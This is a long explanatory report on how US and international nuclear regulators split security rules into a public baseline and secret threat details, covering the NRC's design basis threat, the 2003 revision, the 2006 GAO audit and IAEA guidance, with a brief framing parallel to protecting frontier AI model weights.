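# Public Rules and Secret Threat Details in Nuclear Security, and What the Same Split Would Mean for Frontier AI

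## What nuclear regulators publish about security and what they withhold

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft, sabotage and armed attack. Regulators usually write its rules in two parts. The first is a public baseline of general requirements, under which a power plant must have guards, barriers and controlled entrances, and must be able to defeat an attacker described in broad terms. The second part, the threat specifics, is secret. It covers how many attackers regulators assume there will be, what weapons and skills they will have, and the intelligence behind those assumptions. Details of how each company guards its plant, and where the defences are weak, are also kept from the public.

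The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear facilities, has for decades published its security rules while keeping the details of the threat secret, and there is a long public record of this practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes international nuclear security guidance but leaves the details of the threat to each state. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a related choice. The numbers that make up a trained model are worth stealing, and the companies and their governments have to decide how much to say publicly about how they protect them.

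### The parties and their documents

State agencies have the intelligence, so they produce the threat assessment, which judges who might attack a nuclear site and with what. The regulator turns that assessment into legal duties, and the licensee, the company licensed to run the facility, must meet them with its own guards, fences and money. The NRC has run threat reviews with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979, according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice for the rule that gave the present American requirements most of their wording.

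The design basis threat (DBT) is the attacker that a facility must by law be able to defeat. Engineers already used "design basis" for the conditions a plant has to withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength, and the DBT applies the idea to people. The NRC defines it as a general description of the attributes of potential adversaries. The US has two DBTs, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for theft of material that could be used in a weapon. Neither is a worst case, because the NRC's position in 2007 was that there is no limit to the attacks one can imagine. Its staff instead look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. When the NRC strengthened the DBT by order in 2003, it aimed for the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The DBT excludes active defence against aircraft, which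 the NRC considers the military's job.

The laws and rules on nuclear security are public. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to reconsider the DBT in light of twelve factors, including suicide attacks and help from several employees, and to hold mock attacks on plants at least every three years. The NRC publishes its own rules, including an outline of the DBT, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the public compilation of American agency rules. The outline for sabotage, in the section titled *Purpose and scope*, takes a few hundred words. It describes attackers who are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and armed with automatic weapons. They may have help from inside, and they can come as one group or as several through different entry points. The outline also includes vehicle bombs by land and water and a cyber attack, but it doesn't give the number of attackers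 or the weight of explosive.

An earlier version of the rule gave a loose hint about the size of the attacking force, using the phrases "several persons" and "small group". The NRC removed the phrases in 2007 because it found them highly subjective, and added some detail about tactics with the list of ways the attackers might divide up.

The adversary characteristics document, a restricted companion to the published DBT, gives details that the DBT omits, such as specific weapons and ammunition. The NRC treats the document as guidance, so the agency can update it after a threat review without amending the rule, provided the change stays within the rule's wording. This is useful when threats change quickly, but it also means that the standard a plant must meet can rise or fall without public notice.

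A licensee's confidential security plan explains how its site will defeat the DBT. It covers the guard force, equipment, prepared responses to an attack and protection of computer systems. The NRC reviews and approves the plan. The detailed procedures that guards follow day to day do not need NRC approval, but NRC inspectors may examine them.

Regulators publish only part of their security test results. The main test is the force-on-force exercise, a mock attack in which a trained team from outside the plant tries to get in and simulate destroying a set of vital components. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, an overview written for Congress in January 2014, reports that the NRC carried out 23 such inspections in 2012 and found deficiencies in eleven. In one exercise, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete set of targets. These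 published results show that plants sometimes fail, but they don't include how the attackers got through.

### One requirement, followed through the documents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added vehicle bombs to its published design basis threat in *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994). It had refused a petition to do so in 1991, partly because the United States had seen only one truck bomb attack, in 1970. It reversed that decision after an intruder drove into the Three Mile Island plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center.

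Much of the argument over the change was public. The NRC received 35 letters on its draft. The industry's trade group objected that the wording seemed to require a simultaneous defence against a vehicle carrying attackers and a vehicle carrying a bomb. The NRC agreed that the text could be read that way and rewrote it. (In 2007 it widened the requirement again to cover a vehicle bomb combined with an armed assault.) An advisory committee of reactor experts also complained that the NRC had no quantitative risk assessment to justify the rule. NRC staff responded with further calculations, but presented them to the committee in a closed session in April 1994.

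The current published threat is "a land vehicle bomb assault, which may be coordinated with an external assault". *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, obliges licensees to build and maintain a vehicle barrier system at a stand-off distance "adequate" to protect the people and equipment that prevent damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The rule doesn't give the distance in metres. The distance needed depends on the size of the bomb, so publishing it would reveal part of the secret threat details.

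The size of the vehicle bomb is restricted information. In 2007 the NRC cited "operational security" for leaving it out of the rule, along with the number of attackers and the exact types of weapon. The licensee's authorised staff need the figure because the rule requires them to analyse their site and place barriers accordingly. The licensee must describe the barriers and the purpose of each in its security plan, and must protect the underlying analyses from disclosure.

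The licensee must check periodically that its movable barriers work, and must have either backup power or a manual way to close them if the power fails. The NRC inspects the licensee, which must show on request that it can meet the requirements. If inspectors find a gap, the description is secret while the gap remains open. Once the licensee closes it, the NRC considers whether to release the information.

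So a person who lives near the plant can find out that the barrier must exist, that it must be far enough out, and that the NRC checks it. Parts of it may be visible from the road. But that person cannot tell from the public documents whether the bomb assumed in the calculation resembles one a real attacker would build.

### Kinds of secrecy

Three kinds of restriction apply to these documents. The most familiar is classification. The NRC defines classified information as information that officials have determined, under a presidential executive order, needs protection against unauthorised disclosure. Intelligence reports on terrorist groups are the typical example, and some material in the adversary characteristics documents is also classified.

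Safeguards Information is a legal category specific to the American nuclear field, covering security details that are not classified but that nobody may make public. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* includes a site's complete security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, the size and arrival times of response forces, the unclassified parts of the adversary characteristics document, and the parts of inspection reports that disclose uncorrected weaknesses. Most of what a critic would need to judge a particular plant's security is therefore in this category. Holders must keep the papers in a locked security container and work on them only on computers not connected to an open network. Disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties. The third kind, other sensitive information, includes personal records and trade secrets, and the NRC has said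 that it protects Safeguards Information more like classified material than like these.

Access depends on two separate tests. The first is whether the person can be trusted. For classified information, the person needs a clearance, which the NRC grants after a background investigation. Safeguards Information requires no clearance, but it does require a criminal history check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation and a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable. The second test is need to know, which depends on the person's task. For classified material, the Code of Federal Regulations defines it as a decision by someone who already holds the information that the other person requires it for lawful government work. Passing the first test is not enough, so a security manager whom the NRC trusts with her own plant's plan would ordinarily have no claim to read the plan of a plant in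 another state.

This second test decides who can check the withheld information. An older version of the NRC's rule listed the kinds of people who could qualify, including some outside the industry: members of congressional committees, state governors and local police. That part of the list did not include ordinary residents or independent researchers. Someone who takes part in an NRC hearing can ask for Safeguards Information, but whoever produced the document, or NRC staff if they also hold it, first decides whether that person has a need to know. The hearing's presiding officer settles disputes.

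### Reasons for the split, and its costs

The case for withholding security details is that they could help an attacker plan. An attacker who knew the size of the force a plant had prepared for would know how much more to bring, and one who could compare the weaknesses of several plants could choose among them. For the same reason, the legal test for Safeguards Information depends on whether disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage.

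The case for publishing is that residents live with the risk, legislators have to decide whether the regulator is doing its job, and other operators must meet the same standard. In its 2007 notice, the NRC accepted that the public had to know the types of attack that plants must withstand, and it tried to write rule text that would inform people without compromising any licensee's security.

The 919 public comments the NRC received on that rule suggest that outsiders can find gaps in the published half but cannot check the details withheld. One commenter pressed the agency on cyber attacks, which the draft had not named. Congress had also listed them among its twelve factors, and the final rule named them. Others complained that the rule did not protect against large explosive devices. The NRC replied that it could not specify the attackers' capabilities publicly but believed they were appropriate,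 so these commenters had to take its word. Publication did not guarantee influence either. The NRC turned down about 820 comments asking for steel barriers against aircraft or something similar.

The first drawback of the split is the loss of outside scrutiny of both the plants and the regulator's own decisions. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the NRC's commissioners rejected a staff proposal to add attacker capabilities to the restricted part of the DBT. The vote was two to two, with one seat empty. Outsiders cannot tell whether the staff or the opposing commissioners had the better case, because the capabilities are secret.

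Secrecy also limits shared learning. A weakness that one licensee has found and repaired may still exist at a plant with similar equipment. Publishing the repair would alert that plant's owner, but also anyone planning to attack it. The rule on Safeguards Information therefore requires the NRC to consider the effect on licensees with similar security systems before it releases even a corrected defect. The NRC sees every plant's security plan, so it can pass lessons between plants in confidence. Foreign operators, researchers and other industries that guard dangerous things get much less information. After the 2003 order, for instance, the NRC published the kinds of improvement that plants had made, such as more patrols and vehicle checks farther out, but withheld the specifics as Safeguards Information.

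Rule changes can also reduce what is public without classifying any document. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would broadly revise the agency's security rules. Plants would still have to defend against the DBT, but detailed requirements for barriers would move from the binding rule to voluntary guidance. The published minimum of ten armed responders would disappear, and each licensee would work out its own number and record it in the site's plan, which outsiders cannot read. The standard would also change from "high" to "reasonable" assurance of protection, which the commissioners declared equivalent in 2016. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement (2026) that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of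 the past".

Critics could respond to this change immediately because it was made to the public baseline. On the day of the announcement, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused the NRC of letting owners weaken their defences to save money, in a statement titled *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). The public could comment until July 27. In May, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, compiled a timetable that gives January 11, 2027 as the date for the final rule.

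## 1967 to 2006: how the United States set the threat its plants must defeat

The first American rule about attacks on nuclear plants set out which attackers companies could ignore. In early 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared that Cuba might bomb the reactors. The hearing board admitted him but asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, whether it should consider enemy attacks. Six days later the AEC sent the board a draft rule that excluded the subject, and the board then refused to let Siegel question witnesses about such attacks.

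The AEC adopted the rule in September 1967, and it is still in force as the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). It exempts companies from taking measures specifically to protect a reactor from attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule doesn't define an enemy, and a reader could take "other person" to include a terrorist group.

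Siegel sued and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, described the AEC's reasons for the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The AEC thought that civilian companies could not predict an enemy attack or design a plant to withstand one, and that defending the country was the military's job. It added that much of the relevant information was classified or otherwise unavailable, and that airing the rest in public proceedings was undesirable. Siegel had argued that the AEC should consider the danger over the reactors' whole expected life, from 1970 to 2011. The court thought Congress could not have wanted a company to prove that its plant would survive whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984. More than a decade before the NRC had any secret threat details of its own to protect, secrecy was already part of the case for asking less of companies.

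### The first design basis threat

The NRC, which Congress created in 1974, issued its first DBT for power plants in the late 1970s. The published rule, as it stood before 2007, described several well-trained, dedicated attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from someone who knew the plant. Under that rule and the 1967 rule, licensees had to be ready for the attackers in the DBT, and the government was responsible for stopping enemies of the United States.

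In 1980 Congress passed the law that created Safeguards Information, a category of secret details that a licensee's staff could use without security clearances. This access suited a system in which private companies do the guarding.

NRC staff trained in threat assessment read reports from the intelligence agencies and normally advised the commissioners twice a year on whether to change the DBT. By 2006 the NRC had changed it only twice. The NRC added the vehicle bomb through a public rule after the two incidents of 1993, and made the second change by order after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

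### What the public saw in 2003

The NRC began a full review of its security requirements after September 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it ordered interim measures in February 2002 and tighter control over access to plants in January 2003. On April 29, 2003, it issued three more orders, which limited guards' working hours, set new training requirements for them and strengthened the DBT. Licensees had a year to submit new security plans and another six months to put them into effect.

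The NRC published the DBT order in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but put the new threat in an attachment that the public could not read. In the order, the NRC (2003) wrote that information from the intelligence agencies had led it to revise the DBT, and that the new version superseded the one in its published rule. Until the NRC rewrote that rule in 2007, the rule described a threat that no longer applied to power reactors.

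The NRC (2003) announced that it had acted after extensive "interaction with stakeholders", whom it later identified as federal, state and local agencies and the industry. Residents and independent experts had been able to comment on the vehicle bomb rule in 1994, but this time they had no draft to comment on. In June 2003 an open-government group objected in the Center for Effective Government's *NRC Secrecy Unlikely to Lead to Security for Neighbors* (2003) that the NRC had not consulted key groups and was keeping even the unclassified parts of the DBT secret. By contrast, Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, called the order a positive step, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

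The number of attackers was the most disputed detail. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, petitioned the NRC to require plants to prepare for at least nineteen, the number of hijackers on September 11, and the NRC refused. According to a note the group later added to its copy of the article *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* (Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman, 2003), press reports put the new number only slightly above the old one. The NRC did not publish either figure, so readers could not check the reports.

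### The audit of 2006

Most of what the public knows about how the NRC reached its decision comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Christopher Shays, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, asked GAO to examine the new DBT, what plants had done in response, and the NRC's mock attacks. GAO published its report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), in March 2006, almost three years after the order.

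GAO had access to the documents that the public could not see. Its auditors compared the old DBT, the January 2003 draft, the staff's April 2003 recommendations and the version the commissioners approved. They also read the staff's intelligence analyses, the industry's written comments and the commissioners' voting record. They interviewed the NRC's threat staff and, as a group, three of the four commissioners who had voted on the change. The fourth had left the NRC.

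The auditors visited four plant sites, one in each NRC region, with GAO security specialists. At two other sites they watched three force-on-force inspections, each of which typically includes three mock attacks. They also read 9 reports on force-on-force inspections and 18 on routine ones. GAO then wrote a classified report and a public one. GAO described the two as substantially the same, except that the classified version had more detail about the DBT and plant security.

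### How the NRC chose the attackers

NRC staff had little intelligence to work from. Terrorists had mostly attacked outside the United States, and few reports concerned nuclear plants. Al Qaeda had considered nuclear plants as targets in its original plan for September 11, but officials told GAO they knew of no current plan to attack one.

The staff decided which foreign attacks were relevant using a screening tool they had begun developing in 1999. They started with a list of weapons, tactics and other capabilities attackers might have. They struck out anything already in the DBT and anything a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining item, they asked what kind of group had used it, how often, and against what kind of target. They also considered how easy it was to buy and whether attackers had used it in a stable country or in one at war, because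 they thought terrorists in the United States would have more difficulty organising than insurgents in a civil war. The staff could then ask the intelligence agencies for more information before making a recommendation.

The tool made the staff's choices more consistent, but it relied heavily on past attacks. For example, the staff recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air because terrorists had rarely used that tactic against fixed sites.

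The staff chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number, but thought a larger cell was more likely to be detected before it could attack. They also concluded that if several cells attacked, as on September 11, they would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting this, but stressed that the size of an attack was uncertain. The number was therefore a judgement based on limited evidence, and outside experts might have questioned it if they had known it.

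In January 2003 the staff sent a draft DBT to licensees, NEI, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. The staff asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against and what that would cost. The table compares the industry's objections with the staff's final recommendations and the commissioners' decisions.

| Part of the threat | Industry objection to the draft | Staff recommendation, April 2003 | Commissioners' decision |
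|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None that GAO reported | Increase it | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too large | Increase it, but only to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Several cost too much to defend against, or suggest an enemy of the United States | Lengthen the list, but leave out several that the industry opposed | Removed two more |
| Help from inside | A violent insider would cost too much to defend against | Include a violent insider | Included, but plants could reduce the risk by vetting and monitoring staff |
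| Weight each attacker carries | None that GAO reported | Set a maximum | Lowered the maximum |

NEI argued that terrorists were unlikely to use a bomb as large as the one in the draft, and that the authorities would probably detect it. Some sites also had too little land to put barriers far enough from the reactor. The staff then cut the bomb to the size NEI had suggested, explaining that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the draft's and that including one would not be reasonable or practical. Officials at the NRC and the Department of Energy, which guards the country's nuclear weapons sites, said the smaller bomb was still bigger than most vehicle bombs terrorists had used. One commissioner still preferred the larger bomb and suggested exempting sites without enough land.

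NEI's objections on weapons were mainly about cost. It said one weapon would make the ballistic shielding at plants obsolete, and defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year. NEI put the industry's security spending from September 2001 to June 2004 at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. Compared with that, defending against the second weapon would have been a substantial extra expense at some sites and a small one at others.

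The staff removed a number of the weapons NEI had objected to. They reasoned that attackers had rarely used some of them in armed assaults, and that terrorists had seldom used others even though these were easy to get. But they recommended some of the same weapons for the stricter DBT that covers sites holding material for nuclear weapons.

NEI also argued that the 1967 rule covered the disputed weapons and the larger bomb, because their use would indicate an enemy of the United States. The AEC had written the rule with Cuba in mind, but NEI was using it to argue about what equipment a terrorist might carry.

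### The commissioners' vote

The commissioners accepted most of the staff's recommendations but removed two weapons the staff wanted to keep. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, although nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was readily available and had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. GAO considered the removal significant because the staff had strong intelligence analysis for including the weapons.

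The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for dropping the weapons, so GAO examined the commissioners' individual votes. One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use was becoming more likely, but wanted the staff to study whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A commissioner who supported including both weapons told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable.

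Any change to the old DBT needed three votes, and only four of the five seats were filled. Two commissioners could therefore keep a new weapon out of the DBT, even if the other two found the evidence convincing.

The commissioners also let plants reduce the assumed likelihood of a violent insider through a programme of background checks, drug and alcohol testing, psychological evaluations and yearly reviews by supervisors. They lowered the weight that each attacker could carry because three of them wanted more study of whether a heavy load would slow attackers down. They accepted that a plant must stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment but does not literally have to "defeat" them, which might require tactics that the law forbids private guards to use. The commissioners said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", without major changes, so that plants could adjust.

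### What GAO concluded

GAO called the NRC's process generally logical and well defined. One of its two criticisms was that the staff who analysed the intelligence also collected the industry's objections, which in GAO's view created the appearance that they had changed the threat to suit what the industry thought reasonable. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO wrote that the intelligence itself had not changed. Both accounts could be true, since the staff could have reinterpreted the same evidence. GAO could show that the changes followed the objections, but not that the objections caused them. The staff had also resisted the industry on some points, including the violent insider and one of the weapons.

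GAO's other criticism was that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defend against. For instance, they had not agreed on whether to consider the cost to the plant, or on how to define an enemy of the United States. They had asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on that definition to approve, but the lawyers told GAO that the document they prepared did not call for a decision by the commissioners. GAO had stronger evidence for this criticism than for the one about industry influence, because it had the voting record and found that the commissioners used different criteria.

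GAO compared the NRC's DBT with the Department of Energy's. The department has one DBT for sabotage that would release radiation and a stricter one for sites that hold nuclear weapons or the material to make them. NRC officials objected to comparisons with the stricter version, because thieves would have to fight their way out as well as in, and a stolen weapon could do far more harm. That objection does not apply to the sabotage DBT, which covers the same kind of attack as the NRC's. The department had worked from similar intelligence, yet its sabotage DBT included several weapons that the NRC's did not, and GAO found the NRC's requirements generally less rigorous.

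The department was slower to act on its standard, however. It took almost two years to write its first new DBT after September 11, and another GAO audit, *Nuclear Security*, examined why. GAO noted that the department's sites had until October 2006 to comply fully with the sabotage version, while the NRC's deadline was October 2004.

### Inside the plants

GAO's auditors found that licensees had done a great deal to meet the new DBT. The sites they visited had added cameras, fences, bullet-resistant posts, guards and a second, outer ring of vehicle barriers, and some had gone beyond the NRC's requirements. But GAO thought it too early to say that every site could defend itself, because by November 2005 the NRC had run force-on-force inspections under the new DBT at only 20 of the 65 sites. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), its testimony to Shays's subcommittee, reported that the total had reached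 27 by the end of March 2006.

At one site that GAO watched, mock attackers entered the protected area in all three attacks and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. In two of the attacks, once guards had counted as many attackers as the DBT contained, they left posts covering a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. A real attacking force could have been larger, so even the defenders' knowledge of the secret number could be a weakness. The licensee spent another $37 million on security in the next six months, and the NRC judged its performance adequate in a repeat inspection.

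GAO found problems in 12 of the 18 routine inspection reports it read, and in 4 of the 9 on force-on-force inspections. The NRC had chosen some of these reports, so the proportions may not hold for every plant. In one inspection, the licensee could not produce engineering documents for the minimum safe distance from a vehicle bomb. When it measured the distance at the NRC's request, the barrier was too close to at least two structures. The NRC withheld inspection results at the time, and GAO did not name the sites in its public report.

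### The criticism from outside

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an independent non-profit group, had been criticising the NRC's DBT for three years. At the hearing on GAO's findings, POGO's Danielle Brian named weapons that the public report had left out (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). She said the commissioners had voted three to one to overrule their staff on weapons including rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre rifles with armour-piercing rounds. GAO had described one of the removed weapons as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. Brian believed this was the rocket-propelled grenade, which fits the description, but GAO didn't publicly confirm it.

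Some of Brian's claims went further than GAO's findings. She blamed the commissioners for reducing the assumed size of the vehicle bomb, but GAO reported that the staff had done this before the vote. She also treated industry influence as a fact, but GAO had found only the appearance of it. She said the Department of Energy required its sites to withstand three times as many attackers as the NRC did. She did not say which of the department's two DBTs she meant, which matters because the NRC accepted that weapons sites needed stronger protection.

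In response to the NRC's argument about weapons sites, Brian said that the greatest danger there was a suicidal attacker who would set off an improvised nuclear device on the spot and so would not need to fight his way out. She saw no reason to expect a smaller or more lightly armed group at a power plant.

Brian's strongest argument concerned who would respond to an attack larger than the DBT. The NRC held that federal, state and local forces would help with threats beyond a private guard force. Brian cited Department of Energy estimates that a police SWAT team would need about an hour and a half to two hours to arrive and engage, while an attack might be over in three to eight minutes. She argued that security professionals should first determine the threat, and that the government should then fill any gap at the industry's expense.

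GAO's evidence partly supports her. Force-on-force exercises did not directly test how outside agencies would respond. By December 2005, the Department of Homeland Security had completed security reviews, mainly of protection outside the fence, at only 14 sites. The size of the gap depends on how much stronger a plausible attack is than the DBT, and the public could not know that difference.

### What access allowed GAO to establish

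Without GAO, the public would not have known that the staff had removed weapons from the draft DBT after the industry objected, or that the commissioners had then removed two more. The NRC's announcement had mentioned only its consultation with stakeholders and the final result. The auditors could establish the order of events because they had the drafts. They could also separate the staff's judgements about the threat from the commissioners' judgements about what was reasonable. The secret DBT had combined the two into a single standard.

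GAO did not tell the public whether the DBT was strong enough. It never said that the commissioners should have kept the two weapons, and it did not publish the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. It also did not test how well the four plants it visited could defend themselves. GAO's own access was limited, because the NRC had blacked out classified passages that came from other agencies, and one agency refused to let GAO see its material. The NRC also reviewed the draft public report, and GAO removed Safeguards Information at its request. GAO could not discuss the details of the DBT with POGO, the best-known outside critic it interviewed, so it could not learn what POGO thought of the actual figures.

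### The NRC's reply and the recommendations

In a February 2006 reply to GAO, Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, rejected any suggestion that the commissioners had acted arbitrarily. They had voted on documented staff papers and recorded their views, he wrote, and detailed criteria could unduly restrict their judgement. He also explained that the NRC had deliberately sought the industry's comments while still analysing the threat, because it wanted to strengthen security quickly after September 11. It had since returned to its usual practice of drafting changes before asking for comments.

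GAO did not think this was enough, because threat assessment never really stops and the threat staff would still be dealing with the industry between revisions. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's views. On criteria, GAO replied that it wanted general factors, not detailed rules, to guide the commissioners and make their decisions easier to follow.

GAO later marked all of its recommendations as implemented. The NRC arranged for its threat staff to give senior managers an initial assessment before handling outside comments, and for another branch to evaluate those comments first. It also issued new instructions for mock-attack referees, after GAO found that plant employees with no security background had done the job at one site.

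The evidence that the NRC adopted criteria is weaker. GAO cited only the public DBT rule of 2007, in which the NRC explained that the 1967 exemption was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This made it harder to use the exemption to exclude weapons that terrorists also have. But GAO had asked for the factors that make a threat unreasonable for private guards to face, and how the commissioners would weigh them. GAO mentioned neither when it explained why it closed the recommendation.

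## 1975 to 2021: what international guidance makes public and what it leaves to each state

Each government decides what kind of attacker its nuclear plants must be able to defeat, as the NRC did in 2003, and normally keeps the details secret. No international body makes this decision, but the IAEA publishes advice on how to make it. That advice and one treaty form a public baseline that governments share.

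The IAEA issued its first recommendations on guarding nuclear material in March 1972 and an expanded version, INFCIRC/225, in 1975. It has revised them five times, most recently in January 2011. The recommendations cover theft, sabotage and transport. Governments may choose whether to follow them, but *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) reports that governments regard them as more authoritative than the IAEA's other security guidance. Many regulators told Lackner that their countries follow the spirit of the document but not every word.

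The recommendations are voluntary, but suppliers of nuclear material have given them some legal force by making them a condition of supply. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, an Australian government paper, explains that some bilateral agreements make INFCIRC/225 the standard for guarding material supplied under them. An American export rule, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, requires countries receiving nuclear exports to protect them at least as well as the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 recommends.

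Revision is slow because all member states have to agree. The 2011 text mentions cyber attack in only two paragraphs. The IAEA began reviewing it in 2019, decided in 2024 to revise it, and held the first meetings of technical experts in early 2025. Lackner advises the drafters to name specific new threats only where they cannot avoid it, because the next edition has to last at least ten years and nobody can predict which technologies will matter by then. Apart from secrecy, then, one reason to keep a public baseline general is that details go out of date faster than governments can agree on new ones.

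### What the treaty requires

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, binds the countries that join it. Its security requirements originally concerned material in international transport, and a 2005 amendment extended them to material and facilities inside each country. The British government presented the text of the amendment to Parliament in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), before the United Kingdom had ratified it. The amendment took almost eleven years to come into force. It did so for Canada on May 8, 2016, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2016).

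States must apply the amendment's twelve fundamental principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Under the threat principle, a state should base its protection on its own current evaluation of the threat. Under the confidentiality principle, it should protect information whose disclosure could compromise the security of nuclear material or facilities. This test is looser than the American one for Safeguards Information, which requires that disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage.

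None of the twelve principles requires a state to publish anything about the threat. The United States publishes an outline of its potential attackers, but a state that publishes nothing about them can also comply.

States also have limited duties to inform each other. A state that learns of a credible threat to sabotage a plant in another country must decide what steps to take to inform that country. If sabotage happens, the state where it happened must take steps to tell any country that radiation is likely to reach. The 1979 convention allowed a state to withhold information that would endanger its own security or the protection of nuclear material, and the amendment added the protection of facilities. A neighbour has no right to learn beforehand how strong an attack a plant could withstand.

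### How the IAEA advises states to choose an attacker

The IAEA published its first guide to the design basis threat (DBT), *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat*, in 2009, with help from specialists from seven countries, including the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom. In 2021 it replaced this guide with *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, which covers cyber attacks more fully and gives clearer advice on using a simpler alternative to the DBT. The process starts with the government deciding which agency is responsible for what.

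The agencies then collect information about anyone who might attack. The IAEA recommends using many sources, including intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces, Interpol, transport companies, plant operators and the press. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies should state how much confidence they have in what they supply. For each potential adversary, the analysts consider at least twenty characteristics, including the number of people, the explosives they could obtain, and their funding, computer skills and local sympathisers. They should also consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The NRC's screening tool, by contrast, had relied heavily on past attacks.

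The resulting national threat assessment describes adversaries but not particular attacks. Officials turn it into a DBT through elimination and adjustment.

Officials first identify the targets an attacker could use to cause a release of radiation that the state considers unacceptable. They may exclude an adversary who lacks the ability to do this, but not on the grounds that the plant's existing guards would stop the attack, since a company could later remove defences that the DBT did not require. They may also exclude an adversary who has neither the motive nor the intention, but the IAEA urges caution when the group is highly capable. It recommends recording the reasons for every exclusion and reconsidering if new information arrives.

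Next, the officials group the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and write a description of each. The traits in a description have to be ones that could realistically occur together. The officials should not simply combine the largest group with the heaviest weapons and the best inside help, because there may be no real group with all three.

The officials can then change the description for policy reasons. They might raise the assumed capabilities to allow for poor intelligence or growing threats. They might lower them after comparing the cost of more security with the benefit of the plant, the harm from a successful attack, and what the country spends on protecting other dangerous sites, such as chemical works. They may also consider the confidence of the public and of neighbouring countries. The officials then adapt the description to suit the location and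 design of particular facilities, and invite comments from other agencies and affected parties. One agency makes the final decision.

The IAEA's method therefore openly takes cost into account. Unlike the NRC's commissioners, whom GAO criticised for lacking explicit criteria, the IAEA lists factors for governments to consider, but it doesn't weight them or work through an example. Two governments could follow the method faithfully, with the same intelligence, and decide to defend against different attackers.

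The IAEA also expects operators to comment on the financial and operational effects of a proposed DBT. It doesn't recommend sending those comments to someone other than the threat analysts, as GAO did to avoid the appearance of industry influence. It does keep the threat assessment separate from the DBT, which is a partial safeguard. Someone who could read both documents would see which threats officials had left out, and the recorded reasons might show whether they did so because of weak intelligence or cost. In the NRC's case, GAO had to reconstruct this from successive drafts and the commissioners' votes.

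Threats stronger than the DBT are mainly the state's responsibility. The IAEA advises each state to decide how strong a threat the DBT should cover by balancing cost, the effect on operations and other considerations.

### The simpler alternative, and who sees the threat

The IAEA recommends a full DBT for sites holding the material most useful for a weapon, and for plants where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For less dangerous sites, a government can write a representative threat statement. Officials develop it through much the same process, but with less rigour and often fewer agencies, and they do not adapt it to a particular site.

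The choice affects who knows the secret threat details. With a DBT, the regulator usually gives the operator the description of the attacker. The operator and regulator then work out possible attacks, including the routes, how long each barrier would delay the attackers, and how likely the alarms are to detect them. The operator designs its defences and describes them in its security plan, which lets it choose the cheapest effective combination. As the IAEA explains in its guide to implementing the recommendations, a plant whose barriers delay attackers only briefly could compensate with a rapid armed response.

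With a representative threat statement, the regulator usually keeps the threat description to itself. It works out the possible attacks and the defences against them, then gives operators a list of measures to install. This is simpler for a small company or hospital with radioactive material, which might not have the staff to analyse an attack.

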